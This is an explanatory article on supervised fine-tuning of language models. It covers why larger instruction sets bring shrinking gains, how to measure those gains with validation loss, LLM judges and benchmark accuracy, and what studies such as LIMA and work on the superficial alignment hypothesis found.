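# Why more fine-tuning data brings shrinking gains, and how to measure the coverage and depth of an instruction set

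## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what would proportional gains look like?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains an already trained language model on pairs of requests and desired answers, called an instruction set. It is the usual first step in turning a text predictor into an assistant, and companies also use it to fit a model to a particular job. Adding pairs usually improves the model, but by less and less. Researchers have tried to explain these shrinking gains through the instruction set's coverage, which is how much of the range of tasks and subjects it reaches, and its depth, which is how much a single example can teach a given model.

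Instruction sets have grown from about 10,000 examples for OpenAI's InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Other kinds of training now follow fine-tuning, mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives higher scores for good ones. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, the web edition of the same text, describes about a million requests as enough for an excellent start on those later stages and says that beyond that number "returns diminish quickly".

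### From base model to assistant

A base model has been trained on general text but not yet fine-tuned. During this first training, called pretraining, the model's only task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The task doesn't require it to answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in text. A fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

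That request and its one-line reply are about as easy as a training example gets. The fact was almost certainly in the base model's training data, so the example mostly teaches the form of a reply. A more demanding example might ask for every real solution of 4x³ − 9x − 14 = 0, with a proof that there are no others. To answer well, the model could try small whole numbers, find that x = 2 works, factor the left side into (x − 2)(4x² + 8x + 7), and note that the second factor has no real root because 8² − 4·4·7 is negative. It has to get several steps right in order, each depending on the one before.

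Training treats both examples the same way. The software joins request and answer into one sequence. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the earlier tokens of the reference answer. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that went to the correct token, averaged over all T answer tokens, the form that Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out:

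loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(answer token | request, earlier answer tokens)

A correct token with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, one with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. After each small batch of examples, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss. One full pass through the instruction set is an epoch. The request's tokens do not contribute to the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies their terms by zero, so the model learns to produce answers and not to imitate users. Otherwise the loss is the same as in pretraining.

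### Embeddings and correlation

Measuring how varied an instruction set is requires a way to tell whether two requests are similar, and a common one is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, such that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96; for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes one use of embeddings, a method called SemDeDup that deletes texts whose embeddings are so close that the texts duplicate each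 other in meaning. What counts as close depends on the model that computes the embeddings. Two algebra problems may well have similar embeddings even though one takes a line to solve and the other a page.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities track each other across a group of models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient measures how near the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's, the rank correlation, uses only their order. For n items without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a diversity measure (any number that expresses how varied an instruction set is) ranks five sets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the models trained on them rank 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Then Σd² is 4 and the coefficient is 0.8. With only five sets this is weak evidence, because random shuffling gives 0.8 or more about once in fifteen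 tries. Pooling models from different families can also mislead. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared nine base models from two families and found that loss and judged quality correlated at only −0.35 overall, although within each family lower loss went with better answers on every dataset.

### Three yardsticks

Validation loss is the loss above, computed on answers that the model did not train on. It takes little compute and changes smoothly, which makes it the natural choice for fitting curves. Its values are comparable only on the same set of answers, since some answers are harder to predict than others. The model always predicts from the correct preceding text, so validation loss doesn't measure how well it continues after its own mistakes.

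A second yardstick is the verdict of a judging model, itself a strong language model. Three benchmarks of this kind recur in the literature.

- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, a judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model and outputs the probability of preferring it. The average is the win rate, and a model identical to the baseline scores 50%.
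- Arena-Hard has 500 harder questions. The judge writes its own solution first, a step that *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) introduced for consistency, and then compares the two answers in both orders.
- MT-Bench, from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up; the cubic above comes from one of them. Here the judge often grades single answers, which yields a score and not a win rate.

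LLM judges agree with people fairly well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But the judges favor longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues changed only whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail, the same model's AlpacaEval win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction for length narrowed that range to 41.9%–51.6% and raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) finds lower correlations than at release for every LLM-judged benchmark it tests, with AlpacaEval among the worst.

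A judge's score reflects how good an answer looks to the judge, which is not the same as the model's capability. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, altered a model's Arena-Hard answers to see which changes would lower the score. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered it by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. They also found that a model trained on an instruction set called Magpie beat one trained on the Tulu mix by 18.0 to 4.3 on Arena-Hard, yet did worse on tests of world knowledge (23.6 against 25.5), instruction following (36.6 against 43.8) and safety (43.9 against 50.6). Anyone relying only on the judge's scores would have picked the wrong set for most purposes. Still, judge scores capture something that conventional benchmarks miss, since Zheng and colleagues point out that base models can do respectably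 on those benchmarks while people dislike their answers.

The third measure is accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems with known results, HumanEval runs the model's programs against tests, and IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions about its form. These scores don't depend on anyone's taste, but they are noisy and don't cover tasks without a definite answer. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 3.5 points on a test of 200 questions.

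These measures can disagree within a single experiment. O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one to eight epochs on the same 5,000 examples. In every case, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then climbed, by 40 to 120% on the harder tasks. The judged score on the trained task held steady or rose. IFEval accuracy fell in about half the cases, in one of them from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. The judged score favors these models, because the builders of the training data had refined it until it passed the same judge. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) had earlier reported the same pattern with human ratings. The InstructGPT models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, while their human ratings kept improving with further training.

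A model's loss can rise without its answers getting worse. Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to each of ten correct tokens, for an average loss of 0.51. After more training, it gives 0.99 to nine of them and 0.001 to the tenth, which raises the average loss to 0.70. If the tenth token was a choice between two synonyms, the answer is no worse.

Validation loss can also fall while a model's output gets worse. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), fine-tuning cut validation loss from 1.984 to 1.127, but the model's research plans met fewer of the judge's criteria. The model had picked up the style of the reference answers. Across 75 training runs, mostly on mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one.

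Validation loss is still useful. In pretraining, it tracks downstream performance well. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that results from all its training strategies and model sizes fall on one curve when plotted against validation loss. For fine-tuning, O'Neill and colleagues held the model, dataset and method fixed and varied only the training settings. They found that lower loss went with answers that were judged better, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), the epoch with the lowest validation loss was also among the best on programming tasks. The correlation is most likely to fail when the held-out answers differ from the eventual test. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and Xing (2025) saw no correlation between validation loss and test results on one collection,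 and attributed this to that mismatch.

### The power law and its arithmetic

Gains in strict proportion to data would mean that every additional thousand examples removes the same amount of loss. No yardstick allows that for long. Accuracy and win rates stop at 100%, and loss has a floor of its own. What researchers usually fit instead is a power law:

L = E + C / N^b

L is the validation loss after training on N examples (some authors count tokens instead). E is the irreducible loss, the value L approaches as N grows without limit. E is above zero because a request has many good answers, and no model can predict with certainty which wording the writer of the reference chose. The rest, C / N^b, is the removable loss. C sets its scale, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.

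Doubling N multiplies the removable loss by 2^(−b), whatever the starting N. If b = 0.1, that factor is 0.933, so each doubling cuts the removable loss by about 6.7%, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.1) = 1,024 times the data. If b = 0.3, each doubling cuts it by about 19%, and halving it takes about 10 times the data.

| Examples | Removable loss left, b = 0.1 | Removable loss left, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
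| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 13% |

If the removable loss at 1,000 examples is 0.5, the middle column implies that the next thousand examples remove 0.033. If gains stayed proportional, all the removable loss would be gone at about 16,000 examples, but under the power law 0.38 remains. The value of a single extra example falls faster than the table suggests, because each doubling takes twice as many examples as the one before. At 100,000 examples, one more example removes about 1/158 as much loss as it would at 1,000.

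Both exponents are within the range researchers report. The best-known law for pretraining has a data exponent of 0.28, according to Wang and colleagues, while Li and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.043 to 0.051 for fine-tuning. The law may not hold from the first example, since *LENSLLM* (2025) describes an early phase of fine-tuning before the power law sets in.

Predictions about further gains depend heavily on E, which is hard to estimate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six language models against model size and found that leaving E out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The same problem arises when loss is fitted against the number of examples. A curve with E = 1.00 and b = 0.1 can match one with E = 1.29 and b = 0.3 at 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and differ from it by at most 0.006 in between. At a million examples, the first curve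 predicts a loss of 1.25. The second predicts 1.32, which is already close to its minimum of 1.29.

### Shrinking gains, plateaus and declines

Gains shrink when each extra example helps less than the one before but still helps. On a plateau, more data makes no difference, and in a decline, it makes the model worse. Writers on fine-tuning often use "diminishing returns", "saturation" and "plateau" interchangeably. Li and colleagues, for instance, write that under the power law the loss "gradually plateaus", though the formula never goes flat at any finite N, because each doubling removes the same share of the removable loss.

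A power law is easy to mistake for a plateau. On a chart with an ordinary horizontal axis, the curve looks flat after the first stretch. Its continuing fall is much easier to see on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same width. Noise can also hide the gains. If each doubling adds one point of accuracy and the test has 200 questions, several doublings in a row can look like no change. A claim of a plateau therefore needs a test precise enough to detect the gain that the power law predicts.

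Performance can decline as fine-tuning data grows. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned five models on sets of 60 to 1,920 examples and tested what they knew. Results peaked at 240 examples, and further data often made them significantly worse. A power law with positive C and b cannot produce this decline. The decline also differs from the rising validation loss in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, which came from repeating the same 5,000 examples; fresh examples lowered the loss.

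## How quickly do gains shrink as examples are added?

Gains shrink at very different speeds. In general chat, more examples of a familiar kind can stop helping after a few thousand, while on a narrow task such as translation, the loss can keep falling over millions of examples. The useful comparison is how much one more doubling of the data improves results, and on which metric.

### A short history, 2022 to 2023

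Early work measured an instruction set partly by its number of tasks. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) introduced 1,616 language tasks, such as summarising or answering questions, with an average of 3,106 examples each. The team tested models on whole categories of tasks left out of training and scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers.

The team then varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately, using the 3-billion-parameter model T5-3B. The score grew log-linearly with the number of tasks, up to all 757 English training tasks, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Adding more examples per task stopped helping at 64, when the training set held only about 48,000 of the millions of examples available. The first paper on Flan, an earlier collection of tasks rewritten as instructions, had reported the same benefit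 from more tasks on a much smaller scale.

Training on a wider variety of tasks could also make up for a smaller model. The smaller T5-large scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, about the same as T5-3B after 128 tasks (48.4).

The limit of 64 applies to unseen tasks. Training on examples of the tested tasks themselves still raised scores considerably. An 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of each test task scored 74.3, while the best model trained only on other tasks scored 62.0.

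The best-known early result used a far smaller set. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, taking 750 from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and writing most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers who compared answers to 300 test requests tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 machine-generated examples. They also rated LIMA's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took these results as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style and format.

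LIMA's training set differs from Alpaca's in quality and variety as well as size, so LIMA's win over Alpaca doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6.

- **Quantity:** They drew larger and larger sets from one quality-filtered source, Stack Exchange. The grades did not improve, even with 16 times the data.
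- **Variety:** With 2,000 examples in each set, the varied Stack Exchange questions gave significantly better results than wikiHow, where every request is a "how to" question. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites may differ in other ways.
- **Quality:** Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the grade by half a point, again with 2,000 examples.

The quantity experiment resembles adding examples per task in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. The larger sets came from the same site, so many of the added questions were probably of the same kinds. A small number of examples of a new kind could still make a large difference. LIMA's original training set had no multi-turn conversations. When Zhou and colleagues added 30, the share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, though they used only ten test conversations and did the labelling themselves.

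Other abilities need more data. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, trained LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters separately on mathematics, code and general chat data. They used 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and all of each set.

Chat ability, measured by MT-Bench, appeared with about 1,000 examples and then improved slowly. The researchers call this a plateau in their abstract, but their results section describes a curve that almost always rises. Accuracy on the GSM8K math problems kept rising with more data at every model size. Coding performance followed an irregular curve in the two smaller models and a roughly log-linear one in the largest.

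Dong and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not apply what they learned to the HumanEval problems because those problems differ from the training examples. Noise could also be a reason, since HumanEval has only 164 problems. At an accuracy of 18%, about what the smaller models scored with all the code data, the standard error is 3 points.

### Fitted laws

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, put data and model size into one formula. They pretrained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on translation and summarisation, with up to 25 million examples. For a fixed model, the power law L = E + C / N^b fitted well. Their joint law splits the constant C into two parts:

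L = E + A / (X^a · N^b)

N and b mean the same as before. X is the size of the model, and a sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows. A is a constant for the task and method. The researchers also fitted the law with X as the amount of pretraining data.

Since the two terms multiply, doubling the data removes the same share of the removable loss for a small model as for a large one. The large model starts with less removable loss, so it gains less in absolute terms. An additive law, L = E + A / X^a + B / N^b, would make the absolute gain from data the same for every model. Zhang and colleagues tested both forms on held-out English–German data points. When X was model size, the multiplicative form had an average error of 0.0048, against 0.0079 for the additive form. The two were practically tied when X was pretraining data.

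Under the same law, doubling the model's size reduces the loss as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 2^(a/b). If a were 0.2 and b were 0.05, that would be 16 times the data. The exponents that Zhang and colleagues fitted varied with the task and the training method, so this multiple varies too. Loss usually fell faster with model size than with pretraining data.

Updating every weight gave a larger data exponent than LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices. The law predicted some of the 16-billion-parameter results poorly, which the researchers blame on having only four smaller model sizes to fit it to and on trouble in pretraining one of the large models.

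Zhang and colleagues accept that a few examples can give decent results but conclude that more data still helps, especially when the task is well defined. This is compatible with the LIMA result because the loss measures how well a model predicts the reference answers, and a small improvement in that may barely change its score on a test of general helpfulness.

For broader instruction sets, the fitted gains are much smaller. Li and colleagues estimated the law separately for three domains, using Llama-3.2-3B. They measured each domain's effective data as its own tokens plus an allowance for what the model learns from the other two domains. The exponents were 0.051 for general instruction following, 0.044 for code and 0.043 for mathematics, so doubling the effective data reduces the removable loss by only about 3%.

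These exponents are rough because, for each domain, Li and colleagues fitted five parameters to five measured losses over a ninefold range of data, which left no measurement to check the curve against. The fits were still good enough for their purpose of choosing the proportions of the three domains. With budgets of up to 200 million tokens, the chosen mixtures had an average perplexity (e raised to the loss) only 0.66% above the best of 21 mixtures tried by brute force.

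### Recent measurements

O'Neill and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of fresh data. They used LoRA to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in a single pass over 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 different examples. The examples came from two jobs for business customers, which they label leasing and security.

Tripling the data lowered validation loss in all six combinations of model and job, by a median of 14.4%. The loss fell by about 20% on leasing and about 8% on security. These percentages were nearly the same at all three model sizes, which is roughly what the multiplicative law predicts.

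It is also much faster than the fits by Li and colleagues predict. With an exponent of 0.051, tripling the data removes about 5% of the removable loss, and therefore even less of the total loss. For tripling to cut the total by 8%, the exponent must be at least 0.08, and for a 20% cut it must be at least 0.20.

The data may explain some of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues built each set for one narrow job, and its refined answers are consistent, so an extra example seldom contradicts earlier ones. Answers in a broad collection from many sources may not be consistent. The exponents that Li and colleagues fitted may also be too low.

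Even on these favorable sets, the gain per example seems to shrink within the range tested. In a wider experiment that included Llama-3.1-8B, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 fresh ones lowered the loss by an average of 16%. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it by 5.9%. The two figures are not fully comparable because the first also includes the benefit of avoiding repetition.

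It is less certain whether the extra data also improved the answers. The researchers linked lower loss to better judged quality within a single recipe (the same model, dataset and training method) using 220 models, for which they varied the learning rate and batch size but kept the number of examples at 5,000. They judged only 50 answers from each model trained on a larger set. With so few answers, the standard error of a pass rate can reach 7 points, which is enough to hide a moderate improvement.

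That link does not hold between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of these jobs, but the judges scored Llama's answers lower.

Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, measured how accurately models compare two accounts of the same event or topic. The models had to copy out the statements that agree, those that conflict, and those that appear in only one account. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on between 10% and 100% of 16,916 pairs of texts and scored it by F1, which falls when a model misses correct statements or adds wrong ones.

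| Share of training data | F1, agreeing statements | F1, conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 18.5 |
| 25% | 57.8 | 47.9 |
| 100% | 60.0 | 50.8 |

Training on a tenth of the data produced a large jump, and training on a quarter produced about nine tenths of the total gain. Scores still rose over the two doublings from 25% to 100%, by an average of 1.1 points per doubling for agreeing statements and 1.5 for conflicting ones.

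The early jump probably reflects learning what the task requires. Before fine-tuning, the model could already judge whether two given statements agreed, with an F1 of 86.6, but it had much more trouble finding the right pairs in full texts and copying them out. Imperfect reference answers may also limit the later scores. Language models produced these answers, and human checkers agreed with only 83% to 96% of them, depending on the type of statement, with the lowest agreement on conflicts.

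Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found steady gains over a much larger range in *ACE-Brain-0.6*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to find objects and places in images from written descriptions, a skill that robots need. Each training run began from the same starting point and used a successive release of their data, from 0.26 million to 1.55 million examples. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 69.3 to 75.4, or about 2.4 points per doubling of the data, with no sign of a plateau.

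Even on such a steady trend, an extra example at the end of this range helps only about a sixth as much as one at the start.

Each release also added new kinds of task or image, so the trend reflects both size and coverage. The team tried to separate the two with one extra run, which doubled the data from an early release without adding new kinds of task or image. The score rose by less than one point, compared with the usual 2.4. The team concludes from this that the improvement comes from the number of different kinds of supervision, not the number of examples.

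The evidence for that is limited, because the extra run also scored within one point of the real next release, which was the same size but included new sources. The new sources therefore added less than a point at that step. Showing how much of the whole trend comes from coverage would take more runs of this type at several sizes.

### Public instruction sets side by side

Comparisons of published instruction sets seem to show that size hardly matters. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the base model Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on each of eleven sets. The last two columns give its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and its score on Arena-Hard.

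| Instruction set | Examples | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.21 | 4.0 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.73 | 6.5 |
| Evol Instruct | 143,000 | 8.52 | 5.1 |
| UltraChat | 208,000 | 8.29 | 3.6 |
| OpenHermes 1 | 243,000 | 9.94 | 4.4 |
| Magpie | 300,000 | 22.66 | 14.9 |
| Tulu V2 Mix | 326,000 | 9.91 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.62 | 8.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 1 million | 12.89 | 8.2 |
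| Infinity Instruct Subject | 1.46 million | 36.22 | 35.3 |
| GenQA | 6.47 million | 9.05 | 3.0 |

GenQA is by far the largest set but has the lowest Arena-Hard score. Magpie has less than a twentieth as many examples, but its AlpacaEval win rate is two and a half times as high. Du and colleagues, who built Infinity Instruct Subject, conclude that enlarging a set does not necessarily improve the model, particularly on harder instructions.

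Larger sets in the table still tend to have higher scores. Across all eleven sets, the rank correlation between size and score is 0.61 on AlpacaEval and 0.28 on Arena-Hard. Much of the impression that size makes no difference comes from GenQA, a very large and weak set. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.84 and 0.71.

Those correlations also can't be read as the effect of size, because the sets differ in the source of their answers. ShareGPT and WildChat contain ChatGPT's replies to real users. An already fine-tuned model generated Magpie's data. For Infinity Instruct Subject, Du and colleagues used a model they describe only as state-of-the-art.

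A stronger writer gives the model better answers to imitate, but the judge may also prefer that writer's style. The comparison of Magpie and Tulu by Feuer and colleagues illustrates this risk. The requests also differ in subject and difficulty. Isolating the effect of size would require comparing subsets of different sizes from a single set, with all the answers written by the same writer.

### Which yardsticks flatten, and which fall

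Validation loss is the clearest case of gains that shrink without reaching a plateau. When fresh examples of the same task were added, it fell in every comparison O'Neill and colleagues made. In the much larger translation sets Zhang and colleagues used, a power law described the loss well.

Accuracy on the trained task usually follows a similar pattern. In mathematics, text comparison and finding objects in images, it kept improving up to the largest sets tested. In the studies that allow a calculation, each doubling of the data added from about one point to more than two.

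Plateaus appear mainly in judged helpfulness and in tests on unseen tasks. The evidence comes from adding more examples of familiar kinds. The LIMA experiment added questions from one website, and *Super-NaturalInstructions* added examples of the same tasks. In both cases, a small gain could have continued undetected. An average grade on a scale of 1 to 6 is a coarse measure, and Dong and colleagues still saw slow improvement on MT-Bench after the first thousand chat examples.

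Scores fall mostly on abilities that the added examples don't train. When Dong and colleagues combined all their mathematics, code and chat data, each model saw everything that a model trained on one set had seen, plus the other two sets. At all three model sizes, the combined data gave a lower MT-Bench score than chat data alone, with 6.07 against 6.63 for the largest model. Mathematics scores were also slightly lower at every size, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Code scores were lower for two of the models and higher for the third. Mixing had generally helped when the models were trained on only small amounts of each set.

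Training on a single narrow job can do more damage. After their longest runs, which repeated the data many times, O'Neill and colleagues tested each model on the jobs it had not trained for. Every average score was 0.05 to 0.44 below the untuned model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For three of the four jobs, training had raised the score on that job by 0.32 to 0.66. Even two passes over 5,000 examples noticeably reduced accuracy on IFEval. A developer who tracked only validation loss on the trained job would have missed these declines.

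## Why does each extra example add less?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which can all be true at once. Extra examples may mostly repeat tasks that the set already contains. The base model may already have most of the ability, so fine-tuning adds little. Some examples may make the model worse. Experiments may also not separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training.

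### New examples mostly repeat common tasks

In most large collections of requests, a few kinds of task are very common and many are rare. A random sample soon contains all the common ones, and after that most new examples repeat them.

Suppose that requests fall into 1,000 types. The 100 common types share 90% of the examples equally, and the 900 rare types share the other 10%. A random example then belongs to a particular common type with probability 0.009 and to a particular rare type with probability 1/9,000. The chance that N random examples all miss a type with probability p is (1 − p)^N, so the expected number of types in the set is:

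types reached = 100 · (1 − (1 − 0.009)^N) + 900 · (1 − (1 − 1/9,000)^N)

| Random examples | Types reached | New types per thousand examples added | Chance that a new request is of a type in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 195 | 195 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 704 | 57 | 97% |
| 100,000 | nearly 1,000 | 3 | nearly 100% |

The last column matters for testing. If the test requests follow the same uneven distribution as the training examples, the first thousand examples already cover 91% of them, and the next 9,000 add only six points. On a test that gave every type equal weight, coverage would rise from 20% to 70% over those 9,000 examples. A benchmark of everyday requests can therefore level off while the model is still learning rare skills.

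With a continuous range of frequencies, the same reasoning gives a power law. Let the k-th most common type have a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). N examples mostly cover the types with frequencies above about 1/N, which are roughly the first N^(1/(1+a)) types. The remaining types account for a share of requests proportional to 1/N^(a/(1+a)). If each request of an unseen type adds the same loss, the removable loss falls with an exponent of a/(1+a). For a = 0.25 the exponent is 0.2, which is within the range researchers have measured.

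Du and colleagues found such a pattern when they had a language model label about 7 million instructions with tags, short names for the skills and knowledge that an instruction requires. After they discarded tags that appeared fewer than 100 times, 21,378 remained. A tag that appears exactly 100 times has only about a 13% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000 of the instructions.

Du and colleagues also counted how many other tags each tag appears alongside. The number of tags with d such partners falls as a power of d. They take this as support for an earlier hypothesis that scaling laws come from a power-law distribution of skills. The support is indirect, because a tag's number of partners is not its frequency, and they did not check whether the distribution predicts how fast a model improves.

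Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, write that instruction sets often contain substantial redundancy and many low-quality examples. *OnceSelect* (2026) attributes the falling benefit of extra data in image-text sets to redundant and mismatched pairs. Neither statement separates the effect of redundancy from that of poor quality.

The calculation above also makes the strong assumptions that one example teaches a type completely and that it teaches nothing about any other type. An experiment by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, contradicts the second. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,000 worked solutions to a single arithmetic game, Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.5% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and from 37.5% to 43.8% on a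 coding test. Training on about 20,000 varied mathematics problems, with short solutions and no exploratory reasoning, raised MATH500 accuracy only to 82.4%.

So a model can learn more from a set with one type of task than from a set with many. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits, such as backtracking and checking its work, from the long solutions. But the 14B model became slightly worse at following instructions about form, and another model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained less than a point on MATH500.

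O'Neill and colleagues observed shrinking gains within a single narrow job. Repetition of common tasks also can't easily explain this result unless the job itself has both common and rare cases.

### The base model already holds most of the ability

LIMA (Zhou et al.) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which would explain shrinking gains differently. If pretraining has already taught the model how to solve a problem, fine-tuning only has to show it what kind of reply people want. A reply format contains little information, so a few examples can teach it and later ones add almost nothing.

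In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) take the hypothesis to include the claim that a small number of examples is enough to reach a model's best performance on a task. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The training sets started at 100 examples and, for some tasks, grew to 10,000 or more.

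Accuracy kept rising with more examples, roughly as a power of their number, though it can't do so indefinitely.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake to see what the model was learning from the extra examples. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as examples were added, up to the full training set (7,500 examples for mathematics).

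They also compared two versions of Llama-3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. Someone relying on such a judge could easily conclude that 1,000 general examples are enough. On the multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o chose the specialised model, which also had the higher accuracy.

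These results refute the claim that a few examples are enough for every task. They are weaker evidence about where the ability comes from, because fewer reasoning mistakes could mean that the model learned to reason better or that it learned to use an existing ability more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. In a later summary of this work, Raghavendra writes that further fine-tuning is useful but the data is expensive for the marginal gains it brings.

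Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace them with a length. The complexity of a task, for a given model and a target score δ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with the model's help:

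complexity(task, δ, given the model) = min { length(P) : score of P with the model ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one given a pretrained model. No one can compute the exact minimum length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others stored a small set of trained weights.

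The programs could be very short. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of roughly 150 kilobytes, about the size of a single photograph in a standard image collection. Gaining the last six points therefore required a program around 275 times as large.

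This definition also answers the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues. A short program can reach a good score while a slightly better score requires far more information, so an early jump in scores is compatible with a long, slow climb afterward. However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the search that found it, so a developer who doesn't know which few examples to use may need many more.

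Other experiments suggest that the gains from fine-tuning depend heavily on what the base model can already do. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved in mathematics, coding and science. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved slightly or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and its answers stayed long. Ren and colleagues think it copied the surface form of reasoning without learning the reasoning itself.

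Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, found a similar limit for facts. They looked for training examples that models still got wrong after fine-tuning and checked whether the base model lacked the facts behind them. More passes over the same examples helped only slightly. When they pretrained the model further on documents about the missing facts and then repeated the fine-tuning, accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9.4 to 14.1 points.

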